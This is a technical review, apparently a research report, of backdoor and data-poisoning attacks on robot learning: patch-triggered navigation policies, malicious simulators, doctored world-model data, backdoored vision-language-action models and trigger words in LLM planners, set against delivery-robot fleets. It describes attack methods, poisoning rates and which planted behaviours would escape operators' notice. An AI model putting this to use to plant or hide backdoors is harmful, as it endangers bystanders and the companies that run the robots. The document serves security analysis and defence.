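With the safety software running, the attack depends more on the policy recognising the patch in nearly every frame. For example, if the software averages the last three commands, the robot turns as sharply as the attacker wants only when the policy recognises the patch in all three frames. If it recognises the patch in only one, the robot makes about a third of the turn, and the normal commands from the other two frames may correct even that. A speed limit alone would do much less to stop the attack, because the robot would still turn left, only more slowly.

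### Why a family of patches works better than one

A network trained on a single, unchanging patch can learn a very narrow rule, such as reacting to a few pixels of particular colours. The camera's picture of the printed patch will not match those pixels exactly, so the rule may not apply. If the patch varies during training, a rule that fits only one version produces errors on the others, so the network has to use features that the versions share. The resulting rule covers a range of appearances and is more likely to apply to the camera's picture.

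DGBA gets this variety from a diffusion model, an image generator that gradually turns random noise into a picture. Different noise produces a different but related patch. The researchers then varied the patches' brightness and contrast and covered parts of some of them. For the real-world tests, they printed a single patch from the generator.

They also removed one part of the method at a time and repeated the PPO tests.

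| Version of DGBA | Goals reached without patch | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 89.1% | 83.5% |
| One fixed patch instead of a family | 86.0% | 43.4% |
| No simulated changes in light, size and so on | 88.5% | 56.7% |
| Poisoned steps chosen at random | 90.2% | 51.6% |
| Complete, with 10% of steps poisoned | 87.3% | 88.7% |
| Complete, with 15% of steps poisoned | 81.6% | 89.4% |

Using one fixed patch caused a drop of 40 percentage points, the largest in the table. This fits the earlier results on image classifiers, but the size of the drop may also depend on which patch the researchers picked. The fixed-patch version did worse than BadRL, which also uses a fixed trigger and reached 57.0%.

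The theoretical case for the family of patches is weaker than the experimental evidence. Huang, Ye and colleagues argue that varied patches make the robot's response less variable, but they do not prove the inequality they give for this. They also write that varied patches help the backdoor work across different LiDAR readings. The reason is unclear, because changing a patch's appearance does not change what the LiDAR measures. An attacker could expose the policy to varied readings with a single patch by poisoning steps from many places in the simulated room.

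The simulated changes are also less complete than they first appear. The main text lists perspective distortion and rotation, but the appendix lists only brightness, contrast, partial covering and scale. The change of scale can blur the patch but does not make it look nearer or farther away, because the software returns each patch to its original size before pasting it into the image. The patch is also always in the same part of the image during training.

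DGBA worked on a moving robot, which is somewhat surprising given how badly a shift of a few pixels hurt the attacks in Li, Zhai and colleagues' experiments. The robot's low speed may have helped. A TurtleBot3 of this type drives at no more than 0.22 metres per second and its camera takes 22 to 24 pictures per second, so it moves at most about a centimetre between pictures. As the robot approaches the patch, many pictures will probably show the patch close to its usual position and size in training.

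The clean tests don't measure how often harmless marks on the floor set off this more tolerant backdoor, because they compare a patch with no patch. Testing the robot with other stickers, mats and pieces of paper on its route would give a much better estimate of the false activation rate.

### Poisoning the decisive moments

For most of its journey, a robot can steer slightly left or right without affecting the result. But just before an obstacle, one command may decide whether it reaches the goal or crashes, so DGBA tries to poison moments like these.

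It finds them with a quantity called the advantage, which PPO already computes:

A = R − V(o)

Here R is an estimate of the reward the robot went on to collect, and V(o) is the expected reward in that situation. Suppose the expected reward on an empty stretch of floor is 8 and the robot collects 8.1. The advantage is 0.1, and PPO hardly changes the policy. If the expected reward in front of an obstacle is 5 and the robot crashes, collecting −5, the advantage is −10, and PPO makes a large change. DGBA puts the trigger into the 5% of steps with the largest advantages, positive or negative.

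Poisoning randomly chosen steps, rather than those with large advantages, reduced attack success from 83.5% to 51.6%. Huang, Ye and colleagues explain that steps with large advantages have more influence on PPO's updates. That is true of ordinary PPO training, but their method trains the planted action with a separate objective that, as written, does not include the advantage. A simpler explanation is that the large-advantage steps resembled the test. The researchers put the printed patch in front of an obstacle, where large advantages are likely to occur. If so, a patch in the middle of an empty corridor might work less well.

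### Why the older methods did badly

The three older methods plant a backdoor mainly by changing rewards during training. TrojDRL (Kiourti and colleagues) gives the learner a reward of +1 for taking the attacker's action when the trigger is present and −1 for any other action. BadRL also searches for the situations where the attacker's action would do the most harm. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) proves that fixed rewards of this kind fail in some tasks, however large they are. Its own method adjusts the rewards after each practice run ends, so that the learner gains no later benefit from ignoring the trigger.

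Huang, Ye and colleagues blame changes in the camera image and the robot's safety software for the poor results of these methods. Both explanations are plausible, but the older methods may also be poorly suited to this kind of policy. Kiourti and colleagues tested theirs on video games, where an agent picks from a short list of moves, whereas the TurtleBot3's policy can choose any speed and turning rate within a range.

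*Beware Untrusted Simulators* adapted TrojDRL and SleeperNets to continuous commands and tested them on three simulated tasks with no camera and no safety software. Attack success was 20 to 66% for TrojDRL and at most 7.5% for SleeperNets. But SleeperNets reached 99.8% in a simulated driving task, so its low score on the TurtleBot3 was not inevitable.

Measuring attenuation means comparing each method's attack success in the simulator with its success on the robot, but Huang, Ye and colleagues do not report simulator scores for the older methods. Their results show that DGBA worked better than the older methods on this robot, but not how much of the difference comes from the safety software.

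Using the same 5% poisoning rate for every method may also have put the older methods at a disadvantage. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, poisoning more than 1% of steps in continuous tasks did not improve those methods and often harmed clean performance.

### How far to trust the 83.5%

Huang, Ye and colleagues do not report how many trials they ran. If the trigger worked in 17 of 20 trials, the true rate could plausibly be from about 62% to 97%. If it worked in 84 of 100, the range would be about 75% to 91%.

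The scores are only weak evidence of how many trials were run. One version of the attack has a clean success rate of 88.5% and another has 88.7%. Allowing for rounding, these rates differ by less than 0.3 percentage points. If both versions had the same number of trials, each must have had at least 334, because in a smaller test one extra success would change the score by more than that. The results cover 28 combinations of a policy and a condition, so 334 trials for each would mean more than 9,000 drives. That is possible, but it seems more likely that the number of trials varied.

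There is also no figure for how often a robot without a backdoor does the same things when the patch is present. This matters especially because a normal robot has to turn left or right to get round the obstacle, so the turns might sometimes happen by chance. The success rates combine all four behaviours, so a reader cannot tell whether the turns worked better than the stop.

Testing a clean robot would also check whether the printed patch is partly an adversarial patch, meaning one that can affect a robot with no backdoor. It may be, because the generator is supposed to favour patches that reliably produce the planted behaviour. If the clean robot ignored the patch, that would rule out this possibility.

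One set of photographs shows the robot driving into an obstacle even though collision avoidance was on. At top speed the robot moves about 3 centimetres between LiDAR scans, which should leave plenty of time to brake. It is unclear why the software did not stop the robot. The obstacle may have been too low for the LiDAR to detect, or the software's safety margin may have been too small.

The attacker in these experiments also has more power than the paper's description suggests. Huang, Ye and colleagues assume an attacker who can add triggers to a small part of the training data but cannot change the reward or the policy's design. However, their procedure starts with a trained policy, ranks its steps during further training, trains the patch generator alongside the policy and adds an objective for the planted action. To do all this, the attacker would need to run the training or control the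 software that runs it.

### Depth cameras and robot arms

*Beware Untrusted Simulators* tested two other robots, a TurtleBot2 and a larger Fetch, both with depth cameras. A depth camera records the distance to each point in view instead of its colour, so a flat printed patch would be almost invisible to it. The researchers therefore used a piece of foam shaped like a plus sign as the trigger and hung it from the ceiling. They had varied its position, size and depth values slightly in the simulator.

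The Fetch robot had to carry a ball on a plate to a table 3 metres away. Without the foam shape, it drove slowly and kept the ball balanced. With the shape in view, it turned sharply left, hit a wall and dropped the ball. The TurtleBot2 began to stop for another robot at a crossing, but drove into that robot when the shape came into view.

These tests show that a backdoor can carry over from a simulator to a different kind of camera, but not how reliably it does so. The attack success rates of 92.3% and 93.2% come from the simulator. The evidence from the real robots is limited to videos and speed measurements from two runs of each task, one with the trigger and one without. The researchers also made the real rooms as similar as possible to the simulated ones, using plain walls to hide the background.

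*Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (September 2026) gives success counts for two commercial robot arms. The triggers were common workshop objects in view of an overhead camera. Five of the training demonstrations were poisoned. The attack was meant to make the arm drop a part while lifting it when the trigger was present.

| Arm and task | Normal task completed, no trigger | Planted behaviour, trigger present |
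|---|---|---|
| FANUC, sorting by colour | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| FANUC, packing parts | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| xArm, sorting by colour | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| xArm, packing parts | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Altogether the attack succeeded in 36 of 40 trials. Ten trials per task are too few to give a precise rate, since even 10 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate of about 70%. Still, the results suggest that physical objects can be quite reliable triggers when the camera sees them from a constant position. On the arms, a trigger beside the work area always has about the same size and place in the image, while a driving robot has to recognise it as both change.

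Industrial controllers can block movements that are too fast or too forceful, but the planted behaviour, opening the gripper too early, breaks neither limit. *FlowHijack* likewise reports that an open drawer, an uncapped marker pen or a white bag in the background made a real arm fail at its tasks.

### What remains untested outdoors

Nobody has yet reported a test of a backdoored robot driving outdoors past a physical trigger. Wenger and colleagues took some of their face photographs outside, and Gu and colleagues photographed a real stop sign, but in both studies the network only classified still pictures. *FIGhost* (2025), a study of traffic-sign recognition, notes that most research on physical backdoors has dealt with object detectors. Neither He and colleagues, who tested household objects, nor Zhang and colleagues, who tested contact triggers, used a real robot.

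Speed alone could make a large difference. A delivery robot at walking pace covers about 1.4 metres per second, more than six times the TurtleBot3's top speed. If a patch is recognisable over one metre of the route, the TurtleBot3's camera records it in about 100 frames, but the same camera moving at walking pace would record it in about 16. Bumps in the pavement would blur some of those frames.

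The TurtleBot3 tests took place in a room with stationary obstacles. On a street, pedestrians may stand on the patch or walk between it and the camera. Rain can make paper shiny or wash it away, and low sun can put half the patch in shadow. DGBA's training simulates moderate differences in light and some partial covering, but no experiment has measured how the attack performs as each condition gets worse. There are no published figures for distance or viewing angle either.

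Researchers have planted only single commands, such as "turn left" or "accelerate", in real driving robots. No one has tested Xiong and Jagannathan's hidden routes on a real robot, though these are the greater concern for a delivery company. Such a test would need a real object outdoors, a map the robot builds itself, and many days of driving without the object to measure how often something else on the street triggers the same route.

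## How could a backdoor get into a robot's software?

An attacker can get a backdoor into a robot's software by contributing to a shared dataset, publishing a ready-trained model, training a model for a client, or tampering with the software inside the company that runs the robot. Each route requires more access than the one before it and usually gives the attacker more knowledge of the robot and its surroundings.

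| Route | What the attacker must know | What the backdoor must survive | Who can place the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared dataset | The kind of robot and task | The model's whole training, then any fine-tuning | Anyone who can find a robot trained on the data |
| Published model | Which parts of the model fine-tuning usually changes | Fine-tuning on each user's own data | Anyone who can find a robot that uses the model |
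| Training for a client | The client's tasks, and its maps for a hidden route | Nothing, until the client retrains | The attacker or a helper near the client's robots |
| Inside the company | The robot's software, maps and tests | Nothing, until the next update | The attacker or a helper near the company's robots |

Knowing the map matters most to an attacker who wants to plant a hidden route. The regions in Xiong and Jagannathan's formulas have fixed positions on the planner's map, and someone who uploads recordings to a public collection cannot know where those regions will fall in a future customer's city. That person could teach a robot to stop or turn left at the trigger, but sending it to a particular address would probably take a contractor or an insider.

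Whoever places the object needs no technical skill. A helper could make the floor patch in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* with only the image file and a printer.

### Adding to a shared dataset

Robot recordings are expensive to make, so laboratories pool them. Jayaraj (2026), in *Robotics will not have a clean Llama moment*, gives the example of OpenVLA, an open vision-language-action model trained on 970,000 recorded episodes from many institutions. *!Imperio, smolVLA* (2026) warns that a single malicious contributor could poison such a collection, and tests a word-triggered backdoor on a real robot.

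The contributor does not control which recordings a developer keeps or how much weight those recordings get in training. Poisoning 5% of OpenVLA's collection, the share that Xiong and Jagannathan used, would also take 48,500 episodes, which would be hard to contribute unnoticed. The number could be far smaller if robot models respond to poisoning like the language models that Souly and colleagues tested.

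A reviewer might also notice the bad behaviour. Rathbun, Agha and colleagues (2026) write in *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* that inspection easily exposes openly dangerous demonstrations. That is probably true when a demonstration shows a robot arm putting a fork in a microwave, but a wrong turn in a delivery recording looks like ordinary driving unless the reviewer compares it with the goal.

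### Doctored video that misleads a world model

Rathbun and colleagues describe an attack that exploits world models without tampering with them. These models predict what a robot would see next, so they can generate artificial training data. The attacker sells recordings of robots that people operate by remote control. The recorded movements are safe, and a robot trained directly on them would work well, but the attacker has slightly altered some of the video frames. The alterations take effect only when the buyer feeds those frames into a world model to generate more data.

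The attacker needs a copy of the buyer's world model to calculate the alterations. Rathbun and colleagues consider this realistic because few companies can afford to train their own model, so buyers are likely to use a public one. Training NVIDIA's Cosmos-Predict 2.5, for example, took 4,096 high-end processors.

One version of the attack targets world models that work like a simulator, taking an image and an action and predicting the result. A navigation policy can practise inside such a model by reinforcement learning. Write W(x, a) for the predicted scene after action a from image x, and E(x) for the model's internal description of the original scene. If x′ is the doctored image with the trigger in it and a⁺ is the action the attacker wants, the attacker looks for alterations that make

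- cos(W(x′, a), W(x, a)) low for actions a that are far from a⁺;
- cos(W(x′, a⁺), E(x)) high.

A high cosine again means that two descriptions are similar. The first condition corrupts the predicted future if the policy does anything other than a⁺, and the second lets practice continue normally if it chooses a⁺. The policy earns reward by getting closer to its goal, which it can't do in a corrupted scene. It therefore learns to choose a⁺ whenever the trigger is in view, even though the attacker never changes the reward.

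Rathbun and colleagues demonstrated the full chain in a toy navigation task with one wall, using a small world model called Dino. They trained five policies with 5% of the starting images doctored, and five clean ones for comparison. When tested in the task's ordinary simulator rather than in the world model, the backdoored policies did as well as the clean ones without the trigger, but with it they headed for the bottom right corner and failed. They also chose the attacker's action far more often than the clean policies did, although the paper gives the rates only in a chart.

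A second world model, r2Dreamer, was much harder to mislead because it produced a believable scene even from pure noise. The researchers had to add an objective that steered policies that did not follow the attacker's action into scenes that r2Dreamer rated as poor. They also raised the poisoning rate to 25%, and doctoring that much data would be much harder for a supplier than doctoring 5%. With the trigger present, the average distance from the attacker's action was then 0.08 in a pole-balancing task, compared with 0.49 for clean policies, and 0.51 in a reaching task, compared with 1.41. Performance without the trigger did not suffer in either task.

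The other version targets world models that take an image and a written request and generate a video of a robot carrying it out. The doctored frames make the model follow the attacker's request instead of the user's. The researchers tested this on Cosmos-Predict 2.5 with nine objects, such as a toy bomb beside a gift box and a cereal box beside a stove. They generated 20 videos for each object and condition and counted how many showed the robot arm doing the dangerous action.

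| Camera angle and user's request | Dangerous videos, average | Range across objects |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar angle, specific request | 4% | 0–25% |
| Familiar angle, vague request | 15% | 0–50% |
| Unfamiliar angle, specific request | 26% | 0–95% |
| Unfamiliar angle, vague request | 42% | 5–100% |

Without the attack, the average was about 1%. The supplier makes the recordings, so it can choose a camera angle that the world model handles badly, but the buyer writes the request. In many successful attacks, the dangerous object turned into the one the user had asked for. For example, a cheese grater became a steak just before the arm picked it up, but in the real scene the arm would have been reaching for the grater.

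These videos did not produce a backdoored robot. The generated arms sometimes grasped objects in impossible ways, and the software that works out a robot's movements from video worked poorly on the new scenes, so the researchers could not train a policy on the videos. The tests also measured dangerous videos in general, whereas a backdoor would need the danger to depend on a trigger. For the simulator-like version of Cosmos, the researchers showed only that doctored images degraded its predictions less when the action was closer to the one the attacker chose.

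### When the generator itself is malicious

An attacker who publishes the simulator a robot trains in could plant a backdoor without altering anyone's images. *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, from the same group at Northeastern University, explains how. The simulator occasionally shows the robot the trigger during training. If the robot takes the attacker's chosen action, training continues normally. Otherwise, the simulator ignores the robot's commands for several steps and moves it at random, which usually reduces its reward.

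The researchers prove that the best possible policy in such a simulator always obeys the trigger and is also the best policy for the normal task. The proof assumes that acting at random is never part of the best behaviour, which holds for most useful robots. The attacker does not need to know the owner's task or see the rewards. In one simulated task, the trigger appeared in 1% of steps and the random movement took up another 0.3%. An owner who noticed it could easily mistake it for domain randomisation, the random variation that developers use to prepare robots for the real world.

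Delivery companies use outside tools of this kind. Coco Robotics (2026), which operates pavement delivery robots, said in February that its new model learns from millions of miles of its own fleet's driving. The company also uses NVIDIA's simulation software and Cosmos world models to create synthetic streets, pedestrians and obstacles for its AI to practise on. Rathbun and colleagues' attack needs both real recordings and a widely available generator, and Coco describes using both in the same training process. Nothing suggests that Coco's data or NVIDIA's software is compromised. Coco also describes the recordings as its own, so an attacker would have to alter them inside the company or persuade it to buy others.

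### Publishing a ready-trained model

Companies rarely use a published robot model without changing it, and tuning it on their own data can erase a backdoor. Jayaraj describes the usual process for one open collection of models. A team runs the model, tunes it on data from its own robot and then checks it on that robot.

Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, looked for a backdoor that would survive fine-tuning by users. Their attacker controls a vision-language-action model until its release, but never sees the users' data and cannot change the model afterwards. They found that fine-tuning changes some parts of these models 100 to 1,000 times less than others. The parts that process images and language hardly change, while the part that outputs the robot's movements changes a lot, so they planted the backdoor only in the stable parts. The table gives the results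 on simulated tasks after the user had fine-tuned the model on clean data.

| Where the backdoor was | Attack success after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Parts that barely change | 95.3% |
| The whole model | 42.2% |
| Parts that change most | 10.8% |

BadVLA, an earlier method, managed 31.7% in the same tests. On a real robot arm, the new method reached 79.8% and BadVLA 36.6%.

"Success" here means only that the robot fails. Zhou and colleagues calculate it as

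(1 − S_trigger / C_trigger) × (S_clean / C_clean)

where S is the backdoored model's success at its normal task, C is an honest model's, and the subscripts give the condition. When the real arm had to knock over an object, the honest model succeeded in 45% of trials with the trigger in view and 46% without it. The backdoored one succeeded in 8% and 44%. The formula gives (1 − 8/45) × (44/46), or about 79%. Across all three real tasks, the honest arm succeeded only 29.3% of the time, so an owner might not find one more failure suspicious.

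The attacker also knew more about the users than it might seem. Zhou and colleagues identified the stable parts of their main model by fine-tuning it on the same sets of simulated tasks that they later used to test the attack. The same parts may well be stable for other tasks, but a delivery robot that learns from thousands of hours of street driving would be a harder test.

A publisher can introduce a backdoor by supplying only part of a robot model. Li and colleagues point out in their survey that many systems share the same image encoders, so a weakness in one encoder spreads to everything built on it. Because the publisher does not choose the users, a common object used as a trigger, such as the blue mug that Zhou and colleagues used, could set off the backdoor by accident in many places.

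### Training a model for a client

A contractor can plant a backdoor more easily because theirs may be the last training before the robot goes into service. They could use Xiong and Jagannathan's method of changing the training loss, or *MuTRAP*, an attack on robots that use a large language model to turn a request into a list of actions.

*MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the language model runs on a central server that the attacker cannot alter. *TrojanRobot* (2024) had already noted that attackers cannot reach the training of a model that a robot uses through a trusted outside service. *MuTRAP* gets around this obstacle by attacking the soft prompt, a small set of learned numbers that is sent to the model with each request and adapts it to a task such as kitchen work. The attacker either trains the soft prompt or supplies the data for it. The method requires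 a server that accepts soft prompts, and all seven language models in the tests were ones that anyone can download and run.

The trigger is a word, such as "herical". In a laboratory demonstration, the researchers asked a robot arm on a wheeled base to "serve apple herical". The robot put a toy apple on a cutting board, picked up a toy knife and made a cutting movement at a toy hand. In tests of planning only, requests with a trigger word produced the harmful plan 97.3 to 100% of the time, and at least 99.4% of requests without one produced a safe plan.

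Ordinary performance was similar on average but changed a lot on individual tasks. With the Llama-2 model, the average success rate over six simulated household tasks was 68.8% before the attack and 70.7% after it. Success at working on a computer fell from 96.9% to 61.5%, while success at watching television rose from 4.7% to 50.8%. A client who had figures for a version without the backdoor might notice the drop on the computer task.

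The attacker can plant several trigger words, but the choice of words affects how often other words activate the backdoor by accident. With ten words picked by hand, random other words set off the harmful plan up to 71.6% of the time. When the researchers optimised the words, this fell to 2.5%.

The team, from Binghamton University in New York State, presented the work at a robotics conference in 2026. Gadget's *Secret trigger words can make robots dangerous* quotes Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the researchers, who argues that many robotics companies do not train their own language models and may rely on a third party with more expertise or computing power. His argument is reasonable, but he does not say how many companies do this. Gadget and Popular Science both report the trigger word as "CF" and describe the language model as compromised, but in the paper the central model is not compromised.

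If the trigger is a word, nobody has to place an object such as a box on the pavement, but the attacker must be able to speak to the robot or insert text into its instructions so that the word reaches the planner. A delivery robot that takes only an address from an app might never receive the word.

### Tampering inside the company

An employee or an intruder with access to the training computers can use any of these methods, or replace the finished model file. They can also see the robot's maps, find out which tests a new model must pass, and choose a trigger that those tests don't cover. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* criticizes many earlier attacks on reinforcement learning for relying on this kind of access, and in some cases on malicious software that reads and changes the training computer's memory.

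An insider who wants a backdoor to last would do better to poison the training data than to alter a single model file, because poisoned data can reintroduce the backdoor with every update, while an altered file is replaced when the company installs a new version. But someone with this much access can often misdirect a robot by ordinary hacking, so a backdoor is mainly useful to an insider who expects to lose that access.

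### Which routes are plausible?

A large delivery company that trains on its own recordings is hard for an outsider to attack. Many published attacks depend on the attacker controlling the training process, including Xiong and Jagannathan's loss method and, in practice, the attack on the TurtleBot3. Jayaraj adds that a downloaded model must work with each robot's own control software, and that contracts often limit the reuse of customers' data. Neither obstacle would stop an insider, and a malicious simulator could affect even a company that never shares its recordings.

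A smaller company faces more risk because it can build a product on a model whose training it never saw. Jayaraj reports that NVIDIA now distributes robot models through Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models and data, and that light fine-tuning of one open model needs 22.5 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a single high-end graphics card can provide. An unknown attacker would still have to publish a model good enough for companies to choose, or break into the account of a publisher they already trust.

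The evidence for these supply routes comes mainly from robot arms, household planners and simple simulated tasks. Zhou and colleagues did not test navigation, and *MuTRAP* changes a list of household actions rather than a path through a street. It is therefore uncertain how well either method would work on a delivery robot.

In these experiments, researchers planted the backdoors in their own robots and simulators, so the results don't show how often anyone has tried this on a robot in service. Incident records might not help much either. If a robot once took a wrong turn beside a piece of paper, it would seem to have an ordinary fault, and few owners would search its training data for the cause.

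## What would a compromised delivery robot do?

A delivery robot with a backdoor would most likely stop, slow down or leave its route for a few minutes, much like a robot with an ordinary fault. The behaviours that researchers have planted so far affect driving only over short distances. Making the robot deliver to a different address would be much harder, because separate software usually handles the address and chooses the streets. The effect on a working fleet also depends on how companies build and supervise their robots.

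### Delivery robots in 2026

Serve Robotics has 2,000 robots in 40 cities and 27 hospitals, its chief executive told investors in November (Benzinga, *Serve Robotics Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). More than 500 of them work in Los Angeles (Los Angeles Times, *Growing fleet of delivery bots spreads to 40 L.A. neighborhoods*). Serve's rival Starship Technologies served more than 60 university campuses, but King (2026) reports in *Delivery Robots Abandon College Campuses Like A Failed Military Occupation* that it is moving its 1,200 robots to cities. It now concentrates on grocery chains and hot food (Starship Technologies, 2026). Coco Robotics has about 1,000 robots and plans to have 10,000 (HuffPost Greece, *Διανομή φαγητού με... ρομπότ στο Λος Άντζελες*).

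Coco's robots are about the size of a suitcase and drive at roughly 8 km/h. The customer unlocks the lid with a phone. Serve says its robots have "Level 4" autonomy, meaning they operate mostly on their own but signal for help when they are stuck or under attack. A remote pilot or a "robot wrangler" on the street then steps in.

Serve also owns Moxi, a robot that carries medications and laboratory samples around hospitals. *On the Cyber-Physical Security of Commercial Indoor Delivery Robot Systems* (Alshammari, Luo and Chen, 2024) found 40 models of indoor delivery robots from 14 companies. All had obstacle avoidance and an emergency stop button, and at least 15 could use lifts.

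### Which parts of the driving software are learned?

Streeter (2026), in *Safety at Serve, from Principle to Practice*, describes Serve's software as a set of layers. (Streeter is the company's head of safety.)

- A routing system keeps the robots to places where Serve has checked that they can operate safely.
- Maps, where Serve has them, mark things such as construction zones.
- Learned models interpret the data from cameras, LiDAR and other sensors.
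- An estimate of risk affects the robot's path and speed.
- A rule-based "guardrail" keeps the robot within fixed safety limits.

Learned models make up a growing share of Serve's navigation software. The company used to write its navigation logic by hand, but in December 2026 it introduced a model that infers what nearby people intend to do and adjusts the robot's path, according to Reuters' *Serve Robotics lance un modèle d'IA pour des robots plus rapides*. Serve says the model reduced human interventions by a third and raised speed in crowded places by more than 50%. The company developed it with open-source and proprietary AI models, so some components probably came from outside. The older software apparently remains in use, since NVIDIA's *Robotics and Edge AI* describes Serve as adding large learned models to its existing driving software.

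Coco also uses learned models to locate its robots. Satellite positioning often fails between buildings, so the robots estimate their position from camera images, using visual models trained on billions of images from the game Pokémon Go. A backdoor in a delivery robot could therefore be in its perception, its local steering or its positioning, with different consequences in each case.

### What people would notice

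The table gives rough estimates for one robot that meets one trigger.

| Planted behaviour | What a bystander sees | What the customer sees | What the operator sees | When somebody notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong destination | A robot driving normally | An order that moves away or never arrives | A robot off its route | Within minutes, or sooner with an automatic route check |
| Trapped in an area | A robot hanging around one spot | A growing delay | No progress towards the customer | After several minutes |
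| Circling | A robot crossing the same space repeatedly | A delay of a minute or two | A slow but completed delivery | Perhaps never |
| Sudden stop | A robot that seems to be waiting | A short delay | A stationary robot | Within a few minutes |
| Driving into an obstacle | A crash | A late or damaged order | An impact alert | At once |

Passers-by would have no reason to notice that a robot was heading for the wrong destination. If it reached a thief, the thief would still have to force the lid. The company could lose the order and possibly the robot. It would search for a missing robot but might not investigate a missing meal. Serve completes 99.9% of its deliveries, so about one in 1,000 fails without any attack. At that rate, Coco, which makes about 1,000 deliveries a day in Los Angeles, would have about one failure there every day.

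A robot with the Trap behaviour might not alert its supervisor. Serve's robots send an alert when they detect that they can't get through or can't continue safely, but a trapped robot could keep moving around a small open area where nothing blocks it. The supervisor would have to check whether it was getting closer to the customer. Meanwhile the food would get cold, and a thief would have time to try to open the lid. The robot could also block a dropped kerb that wheelchair users need, a concern that officials in Glendale, California, have already raised about ordinary delivery robots.

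Circling would be the hardest behaviour to notice. The Waste Energy formula of Xiong and Jagannathan involves three crossings between two regions. Suppose the regions are on opposite sides of a square, 50 metres apart, and none of the crossings brings the robot closer to its customer. At 5 km/h, or about 1.39 metres per second, the detour costs

3 × 50 m = 150 m

150 m ÷ 1.39 m/s ≈ 108 s

If the robot then has to return to the side where it started, the cost rises to 200 metres and 144 seconds.

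Khaleej Times' *Dubai set to lead the autonomous delivery revolution* (2026) reports that the technology company Yango designs its pavement robots to deliver within 15 minutes on average. An extra 108 seconds would make a 15-minute delivery 12% longer, and a customer could easily blame a crowded pavement. The order would still arrive, so it would count towards the 99.9%.

Average distances would not reveal much either. If one delivery in ten had a 12% detour, the average distance would rise by 1.2%. Serve's robots recently began to travel 7% farther per delivery, and the company presented this as an improvement in the distance they can cover. An investigator would learn more from a map of the journeys. If a trigger beside a busy restaurant affected 50 deliveries a day, the company would lose 90 minutes of robot time daily, but its records would show 50 identical loops in the same place.

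The sudden stop has the best experimental support, because researchers have already planted it in a real driving robot. It would also look like normal behavior. Serve's robots stop when a pedestrian gets too close, and those of Avride, which operates in Philadelphia, usually stop and wait if somebody interferes with them, according to PhillyVoice's *More food delivery robots — now from Grubhub — will start taking orders* (2026). A supervisor could guide the robot past the trigger, after which it would drive normally. The company would lose only a few minutes of service, unless the robot had stopped on a road crossing.

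Anyone can get the same result by standing in front of a robot, so the main advantage of a trigger is that the attacker does not have to be there. A retired professor in Philadelphia said she had disrupted delivery robots for months to protest the loss of human jobs, before police arrested her for blocking one.

Driving into an obstacle would attract attention immediately. Serve's robots report an impact to a remote supervisor, and the company looks for the root cause before it puts the robot back to work. But an investigation could find only that the robot misjudged an obstacle, which would be true whether the cause was a backdoor or an ordinary error. In March 2026 a Serve robot crashed into a bus shelter in Chicago. CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* quotes a Serve director as saying that the robots could already detect inanimate objects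 at the time. Nothing suggests that a backdoor caused the crash, but a crash caused by one could look the same.

The harm from a collision depends heavily on speed. Avride's robots weigh about 150 pounds (68 kilograms), and Pennsylvania lets delivery robots drive up to 12 mph (19 km/h) on pavements. Kinetic energy is ½mv², so a robot of that weight has about 66 joules at 5 km/h and about 980 joules at Pennsylvania's limit, nearly 15 times as much.

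Braking can prevent many such collisions. Serve's robots brake at about 0.5g, so once the brakes are on, they need about 20 centimetres to stop from 5 km/h and about 3 metres from 19 km/h. A guardrail that measures distances independently should stop a backdoored robot in time at walking pace. If the guardrail gets the obstacle's position from the backdoored model, it may not brake at all.

Bystanders' reports may not reach the company quickly. An Avride robot bumped into a woman on a Philadelphia pavement in May, and she found it frustrating to try to report it.

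### Why a wrong address is harder than a wrong turn

Suppose a robot is taking a meal to 12 Park Street, and a trigger at a junction makes it turn left instead of right. The backdoor is in the local steering, so the street-level route still ends at 12 Park Street. When the routing software finds the robot on the wrong street, it can plan a new route or call a supervisor. The trigger is soon out of view, and the robot completes the delivery after a short detour.

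An attacker could lead the robot along in stages by putting a trigger at every junction. The model would need separate backdoors for left and right unless all the turns were in the same direction. Every trigger would also have to work. The printed patch in the TurtleBot3 experiment succeeded 83.5% of the time. If that rate applied independently at five junctions, all five turns would succeed in about 41% of attempts (0.835⁵ ≈ 0.41). After the first wrong turn, the robot's position would also show that it was off its route.

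Xiong and Jagannathan's hidden routes do not remove this difficulty. Their synthetic maps are 10 metres square, so a wrong destination can be at most about 14 metres away. On a delivery robot, a planner with that range would steer around a bench or a group of people. Their drone maps can cover more ground, but each shows only part of a single location.

An attacker who wanted to redirect a robot to another street would need a backdoor in a learned street-level planner and a trigger that appears on that planner's map. Street maps usually come from stored data, so an object left on the pavement probably would not appear on them. Streeter mentions a "continually learning" layer in Serve's routing system, but it seems to help decide where robots can operate and probably does not react to individual objects.

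A backdoor in the positioning software could cause more trouble. Suppose a trigger made a visual model place the robot one street away from its true position. The routing software would then give wrong directions, and the operator's screen could show the robot on course. Satellite positioning might expose the error where the signal was good. This attack is speculative, since experiments so far have targeted planners, navigation policies and similar models, not a delivery robot's positioning.

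### When every reading looks normal

During a needless loop, the robot's motors, battery and sensors all work. It reports its position accurately and avoids collisions. An operator who checked only for faults would see a working robot making a delivery. A backdoor is primarily a failure of integrity because it lets an attacker choose part of the robot's route without causing any of these faults.

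Other kinds of loss depend on how the attacker uses the planted behaviour. A long stop makes the robot unavailable for other orders. A detour to a quiet alley may let someone steal its cargo, and a collision may injure somebody.

The harm from the same behaviour also depends on where the robot works. A two-minute delay matters little for a pizza, but a long enough delay to medication or a laboratory sample could hold up a patient's treatment. Serve Robotics (2026) reports that Moxi carries both in more than 25 hospitals. A printed trigger might also work more reliably in a hospital corridor than on a street, because the floor is flat and the lighting fairly steady. However, cleaners and nurses pass constantly and might pick the trigger up.

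### One model, many robots

Companies want each robot's experience to improve the others. Serve, for example, describes Moxi's new "World Model" as a system that learns from the whole fleet to improve every robot. This arrangement could also spread a backdoor. If a company installed one backdoored model on 2,000 robots, an attacker could use the same trigger against any of them, without knowing which robot would come past.

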